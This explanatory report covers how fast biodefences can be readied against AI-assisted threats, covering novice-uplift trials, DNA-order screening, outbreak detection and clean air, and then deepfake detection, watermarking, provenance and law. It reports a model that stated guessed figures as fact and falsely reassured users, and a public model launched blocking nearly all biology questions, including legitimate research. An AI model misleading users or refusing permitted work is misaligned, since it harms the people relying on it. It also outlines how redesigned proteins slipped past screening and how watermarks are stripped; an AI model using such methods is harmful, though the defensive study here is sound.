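In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product before it has the evidence for full approval, if the likely benefits outweigh the risks. For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose. Moderna's vaccine didn't receive full approval until 31 January 2022, so emergency authorisation let people have it more than 13 months sooner. Moderna still had to run a large trial first. The trial had about 30,000 participants, and its main result was based on 196 cases of Covid-19. Such a trial can't finish until enough participants have fallen ill, however much computing power is available.

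For some threats, a trial of this kind is impossible. Nobody can ethically infect volunteers with smallpox, and there are no natural cases to study. Under the FDA's Animal Rule, in force since 2002, the agency can approve a countermeasure based on evidence that it works in animals, as long as tests in people show that it is safe. It approved the smallpox drug tecovirimat under this rule in 2018, after studies of monkeys and rabbits infected with related viruses. Approval still came 13 years after scientists first described the drug. Animal evidence is also less certain than evidence from human trials. When researchers later gave tecovirimat to patients in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who had mpox, a relative of smallpox, their sores healed no faster than those of patients given a placebo.

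Manufacturers can save more time by reusing a platform, a method of making vaccines in which only the part aimed at a particular germ changes. On 30 June 2022 the FDA asked for Covid-19 boosters matched to new variants, and it authorised them 62 days later, relying on animal tests of the new version and human trials of a similar one. It could do this because hundreds of millions of people had already had the original vaccine. A platform that hasn't been widely used lacks that track record, and one that works against coronaviruses may not work against an unrelated germ.

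Hospitals can also prepare for trials in advance. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, doctors enrolled the first patient nine days after researchers drafted the plan. Within 100 days, the researchers had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid in use for decades, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, combines several of these methods in its 100 Days Mission, a plan to have a vaccine ready about 100 days after scientists identify a new threat. Meeting that target would have cut Moderna's 342 days by 242, and nearly all of that reduction would have had to come from testing and manufacture.

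### What an attacker can skip

An attacker doesn't need safety trials, approval or consistent quality. In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, Moulange summarises a RAND analysis that found four advantages for attackers in biology. A germ can spread by itself, but people have to make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Making a small amount of something dangerous costs far less than making billions of doses. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known germs that infect humans, and they can keep trying until someone stops them. Defenders have one large advantage because they can work openly, with far more money, better laboratories and many more colleagues.

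An attacker therefore still has to obtain materials and equipment without attracting attention, and do difficult laboratory work without much help. Biologists often stress tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and can't easily get from written instructions. How much AI weakens this barrier depends on uplift, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have used.

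Written tests suggest that models contain a great deal of knowledge about virology. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, each question describes a practical laboratory problem and lists several statements. An answer counts only if it identifies every true statement, so even specialists score low. Chan and colleagues report that virologists scored 22.1% within their own specialities, while the best model scored 43.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model scored 58% on a slightly updated version of the test.

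A high score doesn't show that the model can help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Three more recent studies compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet:

- Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest.
- UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers a study in which non-experts wrote plans for a virology experiment.
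- Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless one.

| Study | Task | People with AI compared with people without | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 |
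| UK AISI | Written plan | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible plan | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 0.79 times as likely to finish | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Hong and colleagues | A typical laboratory task (pooled estimate) | 1.42 times as likely to succeed | 0.74 to 2.62 |

AI helped a lot with work on a computer but little or not at all in the laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core laboratory tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

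These numbers measure different things. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises the probability by a smaller factor, for example from 10% to 34% or from 50% to 82%. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI and ample time beat experts who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

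#### How much the laboratory trial rules out

Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it gives good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices but weak evidence against a moderate one. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

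The tasks were also easier in some ways than a real attempt. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and they didn't ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. They also turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. But participants could work only during the sessions, for eight weeks, and a determined group could take longer.

Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but 55% of the people without AI managed it, as did 69% of those with AI. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that biosecurity specialists rely too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

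In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, offered another explanation for the small uplift. They read the participants' conversations with the models and concluded that the models had often given wrong advice. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, especially when participants asked which pieces of DNA to use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The trial therefore understates what a novice could do with a current model if bad advice was the main obstacle, but it may still be about right if the main obstacle was poor manual skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that seeing a technique mattered a lot. Repeating the trial with newer models would be the best way to find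 out which obstacle mattered more.

#### Where the assessments disagree

UK AISI's laboratory studies seem to contradict the trial by Hong and colleagues, which found no link between how much people used AI and whether they succeeded at growing cells. UK AISI reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But its report gives no success rate for a comparison group without AI, and more than half of the novices in the trial could grow cells without AI, so success alone doesn't show uplift. The link between use and success may also arise because keen participants both use the model more and work harder.

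Earlier trials mostly found no significant uplift, but they were often tiny. Three of those compared in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) had 15 or fewer participants or teams.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic isn't sure whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed this threshold but treats it as if it has. A model crosses the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 could not. Biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time. It made scaling errors of a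 factor of ten or more, stated guessed figures as fact, and reassured users about real obstacles until they challenged it. People who knew the subject were more likely to catch these mistakes.

This makes unreliable AI less useful to biological attackers than to hackers, who can often retry quickly and cheaply. Laboratory retries are slow and use up materials, and a novice may lose days to bad advice without knowing which step went wrong. A biological attacker therefore needs a more reliable model than a hacker does, though not one as reliable as a regulator would require.

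An AI company has an interest in where it draws these lines. In an outside review of the September assessment, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to commission independent risk assessments and work with third parties to develop new tests for the higher threshold. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

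These results don't apply equally to every attacker. Chan and colleagues expect people acting alone to gain mainly information, so they would still have to do the laboratory work. Organised groups can pool their skills and do more with the same information. States start from a high level and so gain less in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter when a state already has specialists and laboratories.

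### Defences that can be ready first

Software makers can use a head start to fix flaws in advance, but vaccine developers often can't do the equivalent, because they don't know which germ to prepare for. If defenders take $w$ days to notice a new germ after its release and $V$ days to produce and deliver a vaccine, the exposure period is at least

$$w + V.$$

This formula doesn't include the length of the head start. If it took a month to notice the outbreak and a vaccine then took 342 days to reach authorisation, as Moderna's did, people would be exposed for at least 372 days. Designing the vaccine instantly would reduce that minimum to 370 days.

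Vaccines and drugs for known threats are exceptions, since governments can stockpile them in advance. So are defences that don't depend on which germ comes next, such as clean air and masks, and measures that stop attackers from obtaining dangerous material. Neither of these needs a clinical trial for each new germ, and if people put them in place before attackers are able to attack, the exposure period can be zero.

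#### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Most large suppliers check who the customer is and compare the requested sequence with known dangerous genes. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a design on a computer into something physical.

Restricting the design software is harder. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. Developers can leave data on dangerous viruses out of a model's training. In October 2026 UK AISI found this effective for open protein models, but warned that further training could undo it. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents let less experienced people use these tools. It recommends several layers of defence because data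 filtering and refusals may not withstand powerful agents.

Screening can miss a protein that AI has redesigned so that its sequence looks unfamiliar while its shape, and perhaps its function, stays the same. Wittmann and colleagues tested this entirely on a computer and published the results in *Science* in 2025. They used open-source design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of the variants.

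The researchers, who included staff at Microsoft, treated the discovery like a software zero-day. They privately told the makers of the screening programs and worked with them on a fix, which suppliers could install before the paper came out. After the fix, the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The journal agreed to let a third party control access to the sensitive data and methods.

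This is one of the clearest cases in biology of a defence arriving first. Well-meaning researchers found the weakness, only a few organisations had to install the fix, and it needed no tests on animals or people. But nobody knows whether an attacker had noticed the weakness earlier. The 97% figure is also a prediction, because the team never made the proteins. An attacker would need only one working protein from the missed 3%, though some of those may not work.

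Tests conflict on how much current models could help someone get past screening. Chan and colleagues cite a benchmark on which every AI agent did better than the typical expert. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten germs. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the design would work in a laboratory. Both results are weak evidence about real orders, because the supplier also checks the customer.

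Screening protects people only to the extent that suppliers take part, and laboratories can increasingly make DNA themselves with benchtop machines. Fixing the four best screening programs doesn't help if a supplier doesn't screen. Old hospital scanners pose a similar problem, but there are far fewer DNA suppliers than hospitals, so a government could plausibly reach all of them.

#### Noticing an outbreak sooner

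Earlier detection reduces $w$ and brings the vaccine forward by the same number of days. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means that only an eighth as many people have caught the disease when the response begins. Those 12 days are also six times what would be saved by making Moderna's design instantaneous.

Public health agencies can test sewage for germs, including those from people who haven't seen a doctor. In 2022 British scientists repeatedly found poliovirus in London's sewage. Officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine, and no case of paralysis appeared. They could act quickly because a polio vaccine already existed.

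Most sewage tests look for particular germs. Scientists can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample and search it for anything unusual or fast-growing, which could reveal a germ that nobody expected. This method costs more and may miss a disease while it is still rare. AI could help sort the results, but people still have to collect samples every week in enough places, even if years pass without an outbreak.

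#### Masks and clean air

A good respirator (a close-fitting filtering mask) works the same way whether the germ in the air is old, new or engineered. An N95 respirator has to filter out at least 95% of test particles, so its maker can measure how well it filters without knowing what the next disease will be. But people have to have respirators before they need them, and in March 2020 American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that a year-long pandemic would require.

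People also have to wear the masks. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, researchers gave out masks and encouraged people to use them. The share of people wearing one properly rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic Covid-19 fell by about 9%. A filter's laboratory rating is therefore a poor guide to how well a mask campaign will protect a population, especially as most of the masks in the trial were simpler than an N95.

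Cleaner air needs less cooperation. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air they have, or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. In a common simple model, the chance of catching an airborne disease in a shared room is

$$1 - e^{-c/Q},$$

where $Q$ is the rate at which the room gets clean air, and $c$ depends on how infectious the disease is and how long people stay. If the chance is 40% with two changes of air an hour, it falls to 16% with six. The model assumes that the air is evenly mixed, so it overstates the benefit for somebody sitting next to the infected person.

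These measures can help even if they are imperfect. If each infected person would pass a disease to 1.5 others, preventing 40% of infections lowers that to 0.9, and the outbreak shrinks. If each would pass it to three others, the same measures lower it only to 1.8. The outbreak still grows, but more slowly, which leaves more time to test and deliver a vaccine.

Fitting out a country's buildings could easily take longer than the 11 months the Covid-19 vaccines took, but the work can start today, before anybody knows which germ to expect.

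### Early access for biodefence

AI developers restrict their models' biological abilities much as they restrict hacking, and the restrictions also affect defenders. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the public model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because people seeking to do harm can make their work look like ordinary research. This also blocked legitimate researchers. Anthropic relaxes the restrictions for individuals and organisations it has vetted through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

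OpenAI announced a programme specifically for defenders on 29 May 2026, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers approved teams free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Teams can apply from any country. In OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, the company lists some of the first users:

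| Organisation | Planned use | Has to wait for human trials? |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Eon Biosecurity | Screening DNA orders by what a sequence does, including new designs | No |
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Choosing and evaluating possible countermeasures | Yes |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory | Screening altered enzymes for treatments, and studying new threats | For treatments |
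| CEPI | Faster vaccine development | Yes |

The same early access is probably worth more for DNA screening than for vaccine development. If biological defenders had a lead as long as the first Glasswing partners' 143 days, a screening company could use it to find a weakness, fix it and send the fix to DNA suppliers. Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was one of the fastest in history, but it was still in early human trials 143 days after the virus's sequence came out. CEPI's access could still matter a great deal if it helps researchers prepare vaccines for whole families of viruses before an emergency, when they have more time.

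OpenAI's announcement describes plans, and its partners write about what the model "may help" them do. The announcement gives no figures for outbreaks noticed sooner or dangerous orders stopped. The closest thing to a result comes from a defensive exercise in Anthropic's September assessment. Five biologists, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. Two of the biologists were plant-disease experts and three were general microbiologists. Anthropic reports that the experts' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped, and the plans would still need years of field tests.

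Moulange wants researchers to run randomised trials of AI with defenders as well as novices. For DNA screening this should be fairly easy. Researchers could hide altered sequences among ordinary orders, give half of the screening teams a new model, and count how many each team catches. They could have an answer in weeks. Testing whether the same model gets vaccines to people sooner would take longer, because researchers would have to wait until the vaccines were delivered.

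## Synthetic media: generating it, detecting it and proving origin

Synthetic media are images, sound and video that a computer has generated or altered. Realistic ones are called deepfakes, especially when they imitate a real person. A fake recording can do damage within minutes, so detection has to be fast to prevent it. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup authorised a transfer of $25 million after joining a video call in which every other participant was synthetic. Detecting the fake the next morning would have been too late to stop the transfer.

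Defenders can run a detector on a finished file, hide a watermark in a file during generation, or attach a provenance record, which is a signed history of the file's origin and edits.

| Defence | When it acts | Who has to take part | What it means if the check finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | After someone has sent or published the file | Whoever checks the file | The file is real, or the detector doesn't recognise the generator |
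| Watermark | When a generator makes the file | The generator's developer | The file is real, came from another generator, or has lost its mark |
| Provenance record | When a camera takes the picture or a program edits it | Makers of cameras, software and platforms | Very little, because most files have no record |

### Why detectors trail generators

Most detectors are neural networks that learn from examples of real and fake media. Developers have to wait for a new generator to come out before they can collect its output, retrain the detector, test it and get people to install it. Meanwhile, other generators come out. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026, about one every six weeks. An attacker who can use the same detector can also keep making fakes until one passes.

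Researchers usually score detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This area equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did most to expose the problem. It tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 2024 that internet users had flagged as suspicious. Open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower than on the older collections their developers had used. Their earlier scores were close to 1, so this drop left them little better than chance. The best commercial detectors correctly classified 89% of audio files, 82% of images and 78% of videos. The files were harder than average because people had submitted them when they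 couldn't tell whether they were real.

Retraining on part of the collection brought the best open-source video detector to 75%, close to the best commercial one. Chandra and colleagues therefore suspect that the companies' advantage came mainly from better training data. They also found that background music, which an attacker can add for free, made fakes harder for audio detectors to spot.

Newer detectors have the same weakness. *DF26* contains five-second clips of one person speaking, as in an official statement or a studio interview. Nine detectors, all trained on face-swap videos from 2019, scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on a recent collection of similar fakes, but between 0.44 and 0.70 on *DF26*. A score below 0.5 means the detector tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real clips.

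The researchers then retrained the best detector on clips from one newer generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its score rose from 0.67 to 0.97 on clips from Grok Imagine, which was not in its training data, and from 0.77 to 0.96 on clips from Google's Veo 3.1. It stayed at 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Retraining the detector on clips from LTX 2.3 instead lowered its average score. Fresh examples can help a great deal, but a defender can't tell in advance which generators they will help with.

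A high score on a standard test can also mislead. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes how results on one large image collection reflected differences in compression and resolution between the real and fake files, so a detector could do well without learning anything about fakes. The paper also cites a test in which simple reductions in image quality defeated most open-source detectors, and social media platforms reduce quality every time they compress a file.

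### How well people do

Unaided viewers are poor detectors too:

| Test | Material | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | Deliberately difficult images | 165 | 54% correct |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent five-second clips of speakers | About 118, mostly students | 53% of fakes and 76% of real clips correct |
| Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), in *Synthetic Realities* | Historical, film and nature clips | 87 | 60% correct |

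Participants in Shykula and colleagues' study called 53% of fake clips fake, but only 24% of real ones. Shykula and colleagues describe the 53% as barely above chance, which is too harsh given that 29-percentage-point gap. Participants were guessing, though, when LTX 2.3 had made the clip by animating the first frame of a real video. They called 25% of these clips fake, almost the same as the rate for real clips.

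Sarfraz and colleagues found the opposite for animated stills, which their participants identified 79% of the time. The two studies used different models and scenes, so we can learn little about animated stills in general from either result.

Groups may do better than individuals. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) studies a Reddit forum where people discuss suspicious media. It cites earlier experiments in which crowds improved when they could also see a detector's verdict. People and detectors make different mistakes, so each can correct some of the other's. In *DF26*, three detectors scored about 0.80 to 0.84 on the LTX clips that people couldn't distinguish from real ones.

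### A limit on any detector

Even an ideal detector can't tell generated media from authentic media unless the two differ in some way. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) uses the size of that difference to bound how well any detector can perform. The proof was written for text but applies equally to images and sound.

The bound depends on the total variation distance, or TV, between machine-made and human-made items. Let $P_M(E)$ be the chance that a machine-made item falls in some set $E$, and $P_H(E)$ the chance that a human-made one does. Then

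$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_E \left| P_M(E) - P_H(E) \right|.$$

TV is 0 if the two kinds of item are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. The items that a detector flags are one such set, so the share of fakes it catches can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most TV. Working out the area under the best curve that obeys this rule gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \frac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}.$$

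Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distributions of human and AI-generated text differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. It limits a detector's AUROC, a measure of how well it separates the two, to 0.595 when TV is 0.1 and 0.875 when TV is 0.5. Catching 95% of fakes with 5% false alarms requires a TV of at least 0.9. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that TV was shrinking as language models improved, which would make even the best possible detector worse over time.

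The bound also shows how much real and generated video must still differ for a detector to reach a given score. A score of 0.84 on the LTX clips implies a TV of at least 0.43, and 0.97 on the Grok clips implies at least 0.75, provided that the detector isn't exploiting some accidental difference between the files. So today's detectors fail on new video mostly because their training is out of date, rather than because the fakes have become undetectable.

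*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty et al., 2023) argues in reply that the bound is much less restrictive when a detector can examine many items from the same source. As long as real and fake items differ, even slightly, TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. Suppose a feature appears in 55% of fake items and 45% of real ones. TV is 0.1 for a single item and about 0.68 for 100 independent items, which raises the limit on AUROC to 0.95. For 400 items, TV is about 0.95 and the limit is above 0.99.

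This helps a platform investigating an account with hundreds of posts. It helps a person who gets one phone call in a cloned voice much less, although a longer call gives a detector more to analyse.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Take 10,000 items, of which 1% are fake, and a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real items. It flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real items. Only 95 of the 590 flagged items, or 16%, are fake. In general, if a share $\pi$ of items are fake, and the detector catches a share $t$ of fakes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of real items, the share of flagged items that are fake is

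$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

| Items that are fake | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Flagged items that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 1% | 13.5% | 5% | 3% |

The third row roughly matches the situation of a fact-checker whose readers send in only suspicious files. The same detector is useful there but nearly useless for automatically judging everything people upload. A platform could still use it to narrow 10,000 items to 590 for closer inspection, if it can pay people to inspect them.

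The last row uses a measured result from *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026), which tested twelve image detectors on recent AI-generated images. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, none caught more than 13.5% of the fakes. The paper also tested the detectors on 9,115 ordinary smartphone photos. Several wrongly flagged no more than 11% of the photos when their settings were based on older fakes, but with settings based on recent fakes, the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91%.

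Phones increasingly use neural networks to sharpen and combine exposures, which could make real photos look more like generated ones. But that can explain only part of this result, because most of the photos came from older phones. The result might be worse for newer phones, but the collection has too few of their photos to tell.

### Hiding a signal in the file

A watermark avoids the bound by deliberately adding a difference. For example, a secret key might mark each of 10,000 patches of an image as "slightly brighter" or "slightly darker", and the generator would adjust the patches to match. An unmarked image agrees with the key in about 5,000 patches, with a standard deviation of 50. If compression garbles the marked image until only 5,500 patches agree, the total is still ten standard deviations above chance, which is enough to detect the watermark even though no single patch would be.

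SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, also puts the signal into the image itself, but uses trained neural networks instead of this simple pattern. OpenAI, which adopted SynthID in 2026, says the watermark may survive changes such as screenshots, though not every edit. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed in 2023 that an attacker could remove several kinds of invisible watermark by adding noise to an image and having another model redraw it.

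Watermarks work only if the generator adds them. A company that runs its model on its own servers can mark all its output, but anyone who runs a downloaded model can skip that step. In the original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, users could turn off the watermark by deleting a line of code. LTX 2.3, whose animated stills fooled people, is an open model that makes a five-second clip in about three minutes on one data-centre chip. A developer could train a model's weights to produce the mark, but a user could then weaken it with further training.

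A watermark can also be used to discredit a real photograph. Someone could ask a chatbot to make a trivial edit and then circulate the edited copy, which would carry a genuine AI watermark.

### Signing a file's history

The main standard for provenance comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. A camera or editing program that follows the standard writes a record of what it did, for example that it took a photo at a certain time or added an object with AI. It adds a hash of the image to the record and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the image has changed since. The next program to edit the file adds its own signed record, which refers back to the earlier one.

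A C2PA record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI says that uploading, downloading, resizing or screenshotting an image, or changing its file format, can remove or break the record. An attacker can also delete it. OpenAI therefore now puts both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark in the images its tools generate.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a scene was real. In 2025 a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode on Nikon's Z6 III to make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

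Apple (2026) objects that C2PA records begin after capture, so a failure at any later step can corrupt the chain without the viewer noticing. Apple's alternative, Reference Image, is an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro, which it announced in September. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains how it works:

1. The camera sensor signs its raw data before any software has processed it, using a key that never leaves the sensor.
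2. The phone adds two timestamps from Apple, one from before the photo and one from after it. Tsai (2026), in *Apple Reference Image*, quotes Apple as saying that phones fetch a new timestamp every 15 minutes on average, so the photo's time is usually known fairly closely.
3. If the owner later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signatures, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign that.

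Every such picture carries the same Apple signature, so the signature doesn't identify the photographer. Apple can revoke a single photo or everything from one sensor. But a sensor will accurately record a fake that someone displays on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection at once, and Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the company's fraud checks cover this case.

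### Who uses these systems

Leica sold the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Google brought it to its Pixel phones in 2025. By early 2026 the coalition behind C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. Google says it has watermarked over 100 billion images and videos, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. That total doesn't show what share of harmful fakes carry a mark. The Next Web's article points out that many generators come from developers with little incentive to join the coalition.

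Checking where a file came from is still awkward. OpenAI offers a free public checker, but it looks only for content from OpenAI's own tools. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, says the checker can't handle video. People can ask Google's Gemini whether a file has a SynthID mark or C2PA record. A viewer who suspects a clip may therefore have to try several services, and if they find nothing, the viewer still knows little about whether the clip is synthetic.

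Platforms are the weakest part of the system for telling viewers where media came from. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA record attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see this. That year *Indicator*, a publication about online deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on several platforms, which labelled only about 30% of them.

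Some platforms have changed their practice since then. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026) describes how YouTube began to label some undisclosed AI content automatically in 2026. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, according to *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (The News International, 2026). Only a repeat of the 2025 tests would show how much these changes have helped.

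Viewers see a photo's provenance record only if the camera signs the photo, the editing program keeps the record, and the platform both preserves and displays it. If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time, only 41% of photos reach viewers with a visible record. People also keep their phones for years, so a feature of the newest model reaches most of them slowly.

### Laws and harm on the same calendar

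Lawmakers have lately turned some of these voluntary measures into duties. The table sets the legal dates beside technical changes and known harm:

| Date | Technology and misuse | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | A Reddit user posts face-swap pornography of celebrities | |
| 2024 | Arup loses $25 million, and sexual deepfakes spread in South Korean schools | |
| May 2025 | | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones |
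| May 2026 | OpenAI adds SynthID to its images | US platforms must start removing reported intimate images within 48 hours |
| August 2026 | | Transparency duties begin in the EU and California |
| September 2026 | Apple announces signing at the sensor | |
| December 2026 | | EU grace period for older generators ends, and a ban on "nudifier" tools begins |
| January 2027 | | California's duties for large platforms begin |
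| January 2028 | | California's duties for makers of new cameras begin |

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of generators must add machine-readable marks to their output, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, dates these duties from 2 August. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

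California also postponed its law, from January to August 2026. It requires developers of large generators to embed hidden disclosures and offer a free way to check for them. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data in a file and may not knowingly remove it, which addresses the failure the *Washington Post* found. None of these laws can make an anonymous person with a downloaded model add a watermark.

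The harm grew while this work was under way. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, cites figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery. The charity assessed 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Better reporting could explain some of this 260-fold increase, but hardly all of it. In South Korea, sexual deepfakes of pupils and teachers affected more than 500 schools in 2024, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors. Complaints to the FBI that mention synthetic media have risen more than tenfold. Raza uses complaints because the FBI's loss figures mix deepfakes with other kinds of fraud.

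Raza's main argument is that researchers prepared for different harms from the ones that occurred. Of 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake, 71% were about videos of public figures. One was about intimate images that people make of classmates or acquaintances, and none was about live scam calls. The search covered security conferences poorly, so it probably missed some papers on these two harms, but not enough to close the gap. Raza found no documented case of a fake video changing the result of a 2024 election. Journalists and ordinary users, not automated detectors, exposed most of the fakes that circulated. The nearest thing to a counterexample is an audio recording released just before Slovakia's 2023 election, but nobody has shown that it decided the outcome.

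Even a perfect detector would often do little for victims of fake intimate images. Pupils who pass an image round may already know it is fake, and labelling it doesn't undo the humiliation. Victims need people to stop making the images and platforms to remove them. The free service StopNCII lets a victim compute a hash of an image on their own phone. Participating platforms then use the hash to block copies without receiving the original. This can't stop people sharing images in encrypted group chats, which is how most of the South Korean ones spread.

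People can protect themselves against fraud at little cost without having to recognise fakes. A company can require staff to call back on a number they already have before making a large payment, and a family can agree on a password. These precautions keep working as voice generators improve, and people could have adopted them before voice cloning existed.

### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes also help people who want to deny something real. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photo of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated. The tactic is older than generative AI. Gregory recalls that about fifteen years ago, people often claimed that genuine footage from places like Syria was fake, which led him and his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS to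 start building tools for verifiable photography.

In experiments published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested with more than 15,000 American adults whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing a real scandal as misinformation. The politicians gained support when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video, so false denials may work better against video now.

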